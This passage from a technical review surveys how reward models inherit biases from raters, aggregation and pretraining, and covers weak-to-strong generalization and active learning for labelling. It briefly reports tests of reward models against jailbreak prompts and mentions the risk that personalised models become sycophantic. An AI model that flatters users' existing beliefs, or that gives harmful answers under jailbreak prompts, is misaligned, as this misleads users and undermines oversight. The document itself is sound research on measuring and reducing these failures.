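Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that this may happen to the people whose choices train reward models. Companies often hire raters through a few vendors, so many raters share schedules, pay and rules. Some may also review violent or abusive material, in a separate job or in the conversations they compare. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that sustained strain makes raters favour answers that validate a distressed user's feelings immediately and leave practical advice until later.

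They calculate that if a fraction f of labels come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the recorded preference for that kind of answer rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which raises the score gap from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions leaves the gap at 0.12.

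Similarity between raters also makes the average shift of three points harder to measure precisely, though it does not change the shift itself. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters, by a standard formula from survey statistics.

Testing the reward model on fresh labels from the same raters would not reveal the problem, because the test labels would contain the same shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore propose checking whether preferences drift during a work session or after a run of distressing material.

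So far, they offer a hypothesis, a framework for audits and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. Their values for f and δ are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among these raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, whose work may differ from comparing chatbot answers. The pilot would use 200 prompts and three versions of one open model, from successive stages of training, to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It could not show that raters' distress caused that style. Testing that would require an experiment or companies' records of what each rater saw and chose.

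### When experts disagree

Most experts in the examples so far lean the same way, but in other cases experts split into groups with different standards. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to mental health questions on eight factors, using the same written instructions. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 means perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Some psychiatrists consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

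The paper attributes much of this to different tolerances for risk and different views on how directive an AI system should be, and concludes that neither pooling the ratings nor hiring more raters would resolve it. Three psychiatrists may not represent the profession, so more raters would produce a steadier average. But averaging a cautious policy with a permissive one may produce a policy that no psychiatrist would choose.

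Reward models usually pool such disagreements without recording who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the judge's identity and perhaps the instructions the judge followed. They prove that, with hidden context, fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model free to give each option any score.

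Suppose a user asks how to stop taking a medicine. Answer A explains how to do it at home, and answer B advises seeing a doctor first. Sixty percent of the experts mildly prefer A and value it 1 point more than B. The other 40% think A is dangerous and value it 10 points less than B. On average, A is worth 3.4 points less than B (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4). But the labels record only that A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them scores A 0.41 higher than B. That difference would be the same whether the minority valued A 1 point or 1,000 points less than B.

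A third answer, C, refuses to discuss the question. The majority ranks the answers A, B, C. The minority ranks them B, C, A, because it prefers a refusal to dangerous advice. The scores below are the best Bradley–Terry fit, with A's score set to 0.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
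| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

B now scores highest, although no expert has changed their mind about A and B, and A still wins both of its direct comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. Here the weakness happens to help the minority, whose objection now counts for more because they rank A last. The model still has no information about how dangerous they think A is.

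The outcome therefore depends partly on which other answers the developers include. The analogy with voting is imperfect because an election normally has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can produce an enormous range of answers, and the ones it produces change as training continues.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that judges may gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the majority could make its preferred option, A, win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The average win rates would then be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B.

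Scores fitted to pooled judgments can still rank options by their average value to the judges. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do when individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild further condition. Ordinary random error may come close to meeting these requirements, but a danger that only some experts recognise does not, because it affects some answers much more than others.

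Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. A reward model trained on pooled choices learns to favor answers that leave the grants out, even though the information is very valuable to the minority who need it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them.

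One response is to measure how strong each preference is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people how much they would pay to get the answer they prefer, partly because annotators often find it hard to put a number on an answer's quality. But money means more to people who have less of it, so low-income students might offer little for information they badly need. Giving more weight to strong preferences can also mean catering to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

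### Whose opinions reward models reflect

If pooling favours some views over others, it may also favour some groups of people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

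How closely models matched people overall varied mainly by model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was strongest for income groups (0.91) and weak for ethnic groups (0.30). The closest match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Telling the models which group's views to reflect did not remove the bias.

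This result is surprising because earlier research found nearly the opposite. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites a finding that language models' opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated and Western people. The two studies measured different things, since a reward model scores answers and a chatbot writes them.

The difference may also come from the way Elle converted scores into percentages. If a model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, the percentages come out nearly equal, and the model will appear to match any group whose answers are evenly divided. Several models could appear to favour the same groups for this reason. The study also does not show how much of the pattern comes from the preference labels, since some of a reward model's values come from pretraining. It is therefore good evidence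 that reward models match some groups better than others on this measure, but weaker evidence that the labels are the reason.

### Modelling each expert or the spread of views

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues for learning what each person wants. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on their pooled judgments will learn to be direct with everyone. If opinion also splits 60 to 40 on formality and length, and the three preferences are unrelated, only 0.6³, or about 22%, of people are in the majority on all three. A model that follows each majority will disappoint the other 78% in at least one respect.

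The simplest alternative is to record which expert gave each label in the training data. The model can then learn a common score for each case and an adjustment for each expert, which may depend on the kind of case. For the medicine question, it would predict that certain experts will choose A and others B. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that kept annotators' views separate did better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority votes.

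An expert's demographic group is a limited guide to their judgments. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that gave a language model descriptions of annotators' demographics along with the text. The trained model predicted individual ratings better than models given only the text, but the demographic information did not cause the improvement. The paper instead builds demographic groups into the model's structure. People in the same group often disagree, so a model that relies heavily on group membership may replace a misleading overall average with misleading group averages.

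Modelling experts separately also leaves fewer labels for each model. By the rule of thumb for ordinary regression, a model with 12 weights and 3,000 labelled cases keeps about 0.4% of the noise variance. If ten experts have each labelled 300 of those cases, a separate model for each keeps about 4%. With 30 cases per expert, it keeps 40%. Builders can reduce this problem by keeping each expert's adjustment close to zero unless that expert's labels clearly support a larger one. The model will then treat an expert who has labelled few cases much like the average expert.

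*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach to cultural minorities. It starts from a general reward model and trains it further on choices made by members of a minority group. A choice gets less weight the further the general model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, partly because a large disagreement may be the annotator's mistake. This reduces the effect of careless labels, but it also gives the least weight to choices where the minority may differ most from everyone else.

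When nobody has recorded who gave which label, a model can still estimate how much opinion varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose A has a mean of 0.77 and a spread of 3, while B has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5. The formula predicts that 60% of judges prefer A. But A's score at the first percentile, among the judges who like it least, is about −6.2, and B's is about −1.2. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some people strongly object to can choose B.

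A single comparison between A and B cannot determine these spreads, because a small difference in means with small spreads also produces a 60% preference. The model has to estimate the spreads from many comparisons of A and B with other answers, and the estimates depend on its assumptions about how opinions vary.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The model's inputs did not identify which were which. When they trained the model on helpfulness alone, differences between answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the combined data. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that something important was missing from the inputs.

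They also tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that predicted a range of scores did worse, at 32.1%, when they ranked answers in the usual way. When they ranked answers by the first percentile of their predicted scores, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from using the range cautiously, since predicting a range did not lower the rate by itself.

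### When a single verdict is needed

Some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A safety filter either blocks an answer or lets it through, and a hospital may not want a patient's treatment to depend on which doctor's opinion the software imitates. Some disagreements have a right answer. If A is dangerous, the experts who prefer it are wrong, and a model that offers it to people who share their view would repeat the mistake. Personalising answers to match what users already believe also risks sycophancy.

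Even then, builders have to decide how to combine the labels. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes research showing that majority votes can under-represent some social groups, and that a model's behaviour changes with the mix of annotators and with how developers handle disagreement. It also notes that scholars of social choice, the study of how groups make decisions, regard the method of combining judgments as a choice about values.

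A builder who models experts separately can still reach a single verdict by predicting each expert's view of a new case and combining the predictions by an explicit rule. For the medicine question, a majority vote would select A. A rule that rejects any answer that more than a quarter of experts consider dangerous would select B, but the builder would have to ask the experts about danger as well as preference.

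## What the model supplies where the experts are silent

When labels are as sparse as they are in the occupational forecast, many models fit them equally well. A small example shows how training produces one of them.

Suppose a model gives every answer 40 points, plus L points if it is long and F points if it is formal. The experts have labelled thousands of answers, but only short, informal ones, which they gave 40 points, and long, formal ones, which they gave 80. L and F must therefore add up to 40, but the labels do not determine either one. Length could be worth all 40 points, or formality could, or each could be worth 20.

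Training usually changes L and F in small steps that reduce the error on the labels. Length and formality always occur together here, so each step changes L and F by the same amount, and the difference between them keeps its starting value. The table shows the final values of L and F for two starting points.

| Start | After training | Long, formal | Long, informal | Short, formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
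| L = 0, F = 0 | L = 20, F = 20 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| L = 0, F = 30 | L = 5, F = 35 | 80 | 45 | 75 |

Both models match every label, but they differ by 15 points on answers the experts never saw. Another thousand labels of the same two kinds would not reduce the difference, while a few labels on long, informal answers would remove it. If the experts scored those answers 70, both models would have L at 30 and F at 10.

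No expert gave a long, informal answer 45 points. The experts who supplied the labels might reject that score if they saw it, whereas they would agree with an error that they shared and the model copied.

The classifier in the occupational forecast, a Gaussian process, starts from the assumption that similar occupations have similar prospects. Reward models start with far more, because developers usually build them from a language model that has already been pretrained, meaning it has learned from a vast amount of text.

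Comparing models can help trace a bias in the scores to its source. Differences between models trained in the same way on the same labels must come from their starting points, and differences between models with the same starting point must come from the labels or the training method.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian and colleagues, who reported the reward models that put "Love" and "Freedom" first, looked for the same contrast in ten public reward models, six that started from Llama and four from Gemma. All ten ranked high on RewardBench, a public test of such models.

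The researchers wrote 54 prompts with small differences in wording. In half of them they asked for the best thing in the world in one word, and in the other half for the worst. They used 263 words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated as the possible answers. Some of the words, such as "success" and "skills", concern *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals. Others, such as "love" and "friends", concern *communion*, or relationships with other people. Each reward model scored every word as an answer to every prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings.

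When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave high scores to words like "love" would not show this reversal, because it would score them highly for both prompts. The groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

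In a separate analysis, the researchers searched the models' entire shared vocabulary for the highest-scoring answers. On average, the top ten for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 and 2.33. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups, but by more in the Gemma-based models.

A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave a less clear result. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference was in the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Those three differences may therefore reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly rather than what the models treat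 as good.

The ten reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues tested the underlying language models. They measured the probability that a small Llama and a small Gemma each gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers. The same contrast appeared, with the same reversal, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those that had only been pretrained.

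They then compared the two language models across their shared vocabulary of about 85,500 words and word fragments, using the formula

score = ½(p + q) × ln(q / p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. The logarithm shows which model favours the word. The average in front keeps the comparison from being swamped by words that neither model would ever use. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the score is 0.3 × 1.61, or about 0.48.

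"Freedom" had the highest score for the greatest thing ever, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### How many labels it takes to override the start

To test whether preference labels remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 training steps. It stabilised about a third of the way through the run without closing.

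The comparisons did make the models more similar. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model came to score communion words such as "marriages" and "families" higher. The labels therefore contained some information about the question, but not enough to answer it.

In runs on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, the source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered more. Mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons. This is not a general threshold, because reward models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons.

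Two reward models from other developers still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the original model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues say separating the two effects would take further experiments.

They also list several limits. One-word answers restrict the questions researchers can ask, though earlier work found similar patterns in answers of a few words. The training runs used only models with two or three billion parameters. The study focuses on two dimensions of value and two model families, and it does not explain how the values pass from the language model to the reward model.

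In the controlled runs, the difference clearly comes from the starting model. The study does not show which model is closer to the raters' views, because nobody asked the raters what the greatest thing in the world is. It also does not show how much the difference would matter in a finished chatbot, because the researchers did not train one against these scores.

### Length, hedging, answer order and style

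Other biases are harder to trace, because raters might have them too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which trained different starting models in the same way. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, started from the same Llama model as one of the Skywork models. The fifth is an older model from 2023, built on a small language model called DeBERTa.

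To measure the effect of length, the researchers had a language model write three answers to each of a set of school maths problems: a correct one, an incorrect one and a padded version of the correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded versions 477. The researchers checked how often each reward model scored each of the two correct versions above the incorrect answer. A reward model that ignores length should do equally well with both.

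The researchers tested for overconfidence by putting a hedge in front of correct answers ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...") and measuring how much accuracy fell. They tested for order effects by listing the possible answers in the question and moving the correct one from first place to last.

For style, they measured how probable each of 4,800 chatbot answers was under one of ten language models compared with the others, as a sign of how much the answer resembled that model's writing. They then correlated this measure with the reward. In the table, the figures for length, hedging and order are percentage points of accuracy.

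| Reward model | Effect of padding | Effect of hedging | Gap between first and last place (maths) | Correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, from Llama 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 24.3 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, from Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 7.5 | 0.24 |
| Skywork, from Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 4.4 | 0.37 |
| Allen Institute, from Llama 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 18.2 | 0.27 |
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 37.2 | 0.18 |

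The DeBERTa model shows the familiar preference for long answers. It chose the correct answer only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when both answers were similar in length, but 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was padded. The four newer models instead often prefer a shorter wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the preference for length.

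The comparison between models supports them. All three Skywork models lean the same way from different starting points, while the two Llama-based models, trained differently, lost 7.5 and 25.0 points. The labels are therefore the likelier source, though the developers' selection of them seems to have set the direction. Some of the loss may also come from faults the language model introduced when it padded the answers.

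**Overconfidence.** All five models penalised hedging, by 22.6 points on average. They did so even when the answer was wrong. On one set of maths questions, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the unhedged version only 0.7% of the time.

Raters who reward confidence would produce this pattern, but a tendency common to all the language models might too. Results on a set of general-knowledge questions suggest that the labels are the cause. The Allen Institute's model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time, while the Llama-based Skywork model did so 8.3% of the time, although both had the same starting point. The labels don't necessarily reflect people's judgments, because language models supplied most of the labels for Skywork.

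**Answer order.** Raters seldom compare answers to multiple-choice questions, so they have little chance to teach a model to prefer the option listed first. On the maths questions, the order of the options affected the two Llama-based models much more than the two Qwen-based ones, although three of the four shared their training. On a broader set of reasoning tasks, it affected the Qwen-based models more, with gaps of 9.5 and 21.1 points, compared with 0.0 and 7.4 for the Llama-based models. The starting model seems to be the main source of the effect in both cases, but its contribution depends on the task.

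All five reward models gave higher rewards to writing that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's, including the two built on Llama. Rewards from the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with similarity to Qwen3-8B's style, and 0.17 with similarity to a Llama model's. These results do not fit the idea that reward models inherit a preference for their starting model's writing, which would lead Qwen-based models to favour Qwen and Llama-based models to favour Llama.

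Fein and colleagues suspect that preference data contain many answers by popular language models, so that reward models learn to reward familiar phrasing. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the DeBERTa model predates Qwen2.5. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B's writing resembles what raters already liked, or is better. The effect is small. The average absolute correlation was about 0.1, and the largest, 0.37, accounts for about 14% of the variation in how the answers rank.

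### Removing a tilt without new labels

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that does not require retraining. To remove the effect of length, they give the reward model pairs of correct answers, one padded and one concise. For each answer, they record the list of internal numbers from which the model computes its score. Subtracting the average list for concise answers from the average list for padded ones gives a direction, p, that represents length. For every new answer, the correction removes that direction before the model computes the score:

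h′ = h − (p · h) p

where h is the original list of numbers and p has been scaled to length 1.

The length correction cut the Allen Institute model's loss on padded answers from 25.0 points to 6.4, and the Qwen 8B Skywork model's from 13.9 to 3.1. A similar correction for hedging brought the average penalty close to zero. Order effects were harder to reduce, and the Llama-based Skywork model's gap on maths fell only from 24.3 to 19.1. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models hardly changed with the length correction, going from 70.1% to 69.3%.

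Removing a direction can also remove useful information. The researchers attached statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked whether reward models gave higher scores to high confidence when the answer was right. At full strength, a correction for confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. They found no comparable fix for style or for the models' tendency to reward agreement with the user.

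In a test closer to real use, each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a maths problem. The length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of the gain came from the old DeBERTa model. Padded answers easily produced a length bias in the newer models, but that bias barely affected which ordinary answer they chose.

### A student that surpasses its supervisor

Pretraining can also give a model knowledge that the experts lack. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this by replacing the human expert with a small language model. They were interested in a future where people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

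They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new cases. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

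If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student closes half the gap between the other two.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in ability. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

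The student learned some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about 5 percentage points for reward models and 15 for language tasks, but finding the peak required correct labels.

Burns and colleagues got better results on language tasks by also rewarding the student during training for confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But this reward strengthens whatever the student already tends to predict, so it would presumably also strengthen an inherited leaning towards "Love" or "Freedom".

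### When the student corrects and when it imitates

A student model can only fill in answers using knowledge it already partly has. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains that a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75% because the two have different knowledge. Out of 100 questions, the student might learn the supervisor's 70 correct answers and keep its own correct answers on 5 of the other 30.

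*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which the supervisor teaches a specialised but easy skill, and the student combines it with harder skills from pretraining. If training on the supervisor's labels goes on too long, the student can lose those harder skills.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result for a simplified reward model. Each answer is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the reward depends on one direction in that space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller region with s dimensions, so the supervisor's labels only have to identify the direction within it. The number of labels needed grows roughly as s^1.5, whatever the size of the full space. If s is 100, that is on the order of 1,000 labels, ignoring constants, even if the full space has 10,000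 dimensions. The supervisor's error still limits how accurately the student can find the direction.

A student model can also outperform its teacher without better knowledge. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a student that has a larger network than its teacher but no pretraining. The student learns the broad pattern in the teacher's labels before the finer detail, where many of the teacher's errors lie, so stopping training at the right time leaves those errors out. At best, the student's error is about the square of the teacher's, so a teacher that misses 10% of the variation in the truth could produce a student that misses about 1%. A student that trains indefinitely ends up with exactly the teacher's error.

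*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds a similar stage in a different kind of network. With plenty of data, a student stopped early fits all the correctly labelled training cases and none of the wrongly labelled ones.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), language models trained on the predictions of a smaller teacher model did better than the teacher only when training text was limited. With enough text, their error rose again until it matched the teacher's.

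The kind of mistake matters as much as the amount of training. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn by a broad class of linear methods. In the simplest case, the student's squared error is

student's error = the part of the truth it cannot represent + the part of the supervisor's error it can represent

In their example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. Suppose one pattern contributes 4 to the supervisor's error and another contributes 1, and the student cannot represent 2 units of the truth. If the student can represent only the pattern that contributes 1, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the pattern that contributes 4, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's 5.

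A language model can easily represent a simple pattern such as a human preference for long or confident answers. The mistakes of a small language model may be harder to reproduce. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less often with their supervisors' mistakes, but they warn that this may not hold for human mistakes, because language models learn from human text and are good at predicting what people will say. They also note that their students had probably seen many of the test tasks in some form during pretraining, which would make the right answers easier to draw out. For both reasons, their results may overstate how well human supervision would work.

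*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most research on weak-to-strong generalization assumes clean data, whereas real supervisors and the cases they label often share systematic biases, such as those linked to demographic groups. It identifies conditions under which the student fails to improve on its supervisor in such cases.

Training on more comparisons weakens the values a reward model inherits from pretraining, but training longer on flawed labels also erases any knowledge in the model that was more accurate than its supervisors' judgments. A disagreement between the model and the labels does not by itself show which is right.

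Li and Cai prove that no number of unlabelled cases can settle this either. They construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and resulting students, but in which the truth differs. In one, the student trained on a certain supervisor's labels has a squared error 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other its error is 1 higher. Telling the situations apart requires correct labels, but perhaps not many. Deciding how much weight to give each of five supervisors means using the correct labels to estimate at most four unknown quantities, however large the student is.

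## Choosing which cases the experts judge

A few labels on the right cases can settle what thousands of others leave open, as with the long, informal answers that no expert had scored. Active learning tries to find such cases automatically. It works as a loop:

1. Experts label a small starting set of cases.
2. The builder trains a model on all the labels so far.
3. The model scores the cases that nobody has labelled, known as the pool.
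4. A selection rule uses those scores to pick the next batch.
5. Experts label the batch, and the loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The occupational forecast used this loop twice after its random start. For a reward model, a case is a pair of answers, so the rule determines which two answers the experts compare.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and coverage

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the cases where the model's prediction is least certain. For a yes-or-no label, these are the cases with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. A second approach trains several models on the same labels and picks the cases where their predictions differ most. *Diversity sampling* groups similar cases and picks some from every group, whatever the model predicts, to cover the range of cases.

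Suppose three models estimate the probability that each of these comments is harmful.

| Comment | Models' estimates | Similar comments already labelled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 200 |
| B | 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 | 12 |
| C | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling treats A and B alike, because the models' predictions average 0.5 for both. Sampling by disagreement favours B, because the models' predictions for it differ. With 200 similar comments already labelled, A is probably a kind of comment on which experts split evenly, and one more label would improve the models little. Sampling for coverage favours C, because it is unlike the comments already labelled. If C is as harmless as the models predict, that label is wasted, but C might also be a threat in slang that none of them has learned.

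### Why choosing saves labels

Suppose experts accept answers up to some length limit between 0 and 1,024 words and reject longer ones. A builder who asks about a 512-word answer learns which half of the range contains the limit, and can then ask about the middle of that half. Ten labels chosen this way narrow the range to a single word, while ten labels on answers of random length would typically leave a range of about 170 words. *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of MIT course notes, gives the error after n labels in a simple case like this as around 1/2ⁿ with active learning and 1/n with random selection.

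This calculation assumes that experts never make mistakes. If they wrongly accept the 512-word answer, the search moves to the wrong half and stays there. A model that weighs all its labels together can recover from a mistake, but only with more labels.

Active learning also helps when the cases that matter are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early filter for sexual, hateful and violent content, harassment and self-harm. Only 0.04% of the user prompts the researchers sampled involved self-harm, so annotators reading random prompts would see one in about 2,500. The researchers therefore drew some cases for labelling at random, some from those the model scored high for an undesired category, and some from those it scored closest to 0.5.

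The test of this mixture started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and added about 2,000 labels in each of three rounds. About 40% of the actively chosen texts were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or about 37 and 2 examples in a batch of 2,000. Active selection improved the filter more than random selection did in every category.

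### Recent comparisons with random selection

Newer studies differ on how much active selection helps. In *ATGen* (2025), which tests active learning for text generation, random selection needed labels for over 12% of a set of trivia questions to match the best active rules at 4%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Active selection clearly beat random selection with three of them, tied with it when using the paper's own method, and failed to beat it with the fifth. The benefit therefore depends on how well the method estimates the model's uncertainty.

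Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tried four rules for choosing which comments to label, two based on uncertainty and two on diversity, with up to 530 labels. None reliably beat random selection, whether crowdworkers or language models supplied the labels. But a language model had already reduced the pool to comments about immigration, and about a fifth of those in the test data were hostile, so random selection found plenty of hostile examples.

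Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained chatbots on comparisons between answers the chatbots had just written. Selecting the comparisons actively gave no consistent gain over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help a small Gemma model that was prone to collapse. With one judge, random selection lowered that model's scores on general tests by 9.6 points on average, while active selection left them unchanged. Oh and colleagues suspect that a pretrained model needs so little steering that random comparisons suffice. They tested only one selection rule, on models with at most seven billion parameters, and used labels from other models.

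### Averages over the labelled cases mislead

Active selection produces a set of labelled cases that does not resemble the pool. For example, borderline cases might make up 10% of the pool but supply 80% of the labels.

| Kind of case | Share of all cases | Share of labels | Model's error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 10% | 80% | 30% | 10/80 = 0.125 |
| Other | 90% | 20% | 2% | 90/20 = 4.5 |

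The builder compares the model's predictions with each new batch of labels before training on it. The model is wrong on 30% of cases in one group and 2% of the rest. That group makes up 80% of the labelled cases but 10% of all cases, so the error rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4% across the labelled cases and 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8% across all cases.

Weighting the labelled cases corrects the error rate for the oversampling of borderline cases. Among 1,000 labelled cases, the model makes 240 errors on the 800 borderline ones and 4 on the 200 others. Multiplying each error by its weight, 0.125 for borderline cases and 4.5 for the others, gives 240 × 0.125 + 4 × 4.5 = 30 + 18 = 48 errors per 1,000, or 4.8%.

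The estimate is less precise than it looks, because 18 of the 48 weighted errors come from only four actual errors. Its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 cases would need no weights and would have a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the usual situation, in which the selection rule changes after every label and no case comes up twice:

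weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1 )

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, and q is the probability, under the rule, that this case would be chosen m-th. Under random selection, the part in large brackets is zero and every weight is 1. With a pool of a million cases and 1,000 labels, the formula gives almost exactly the weights in the table.

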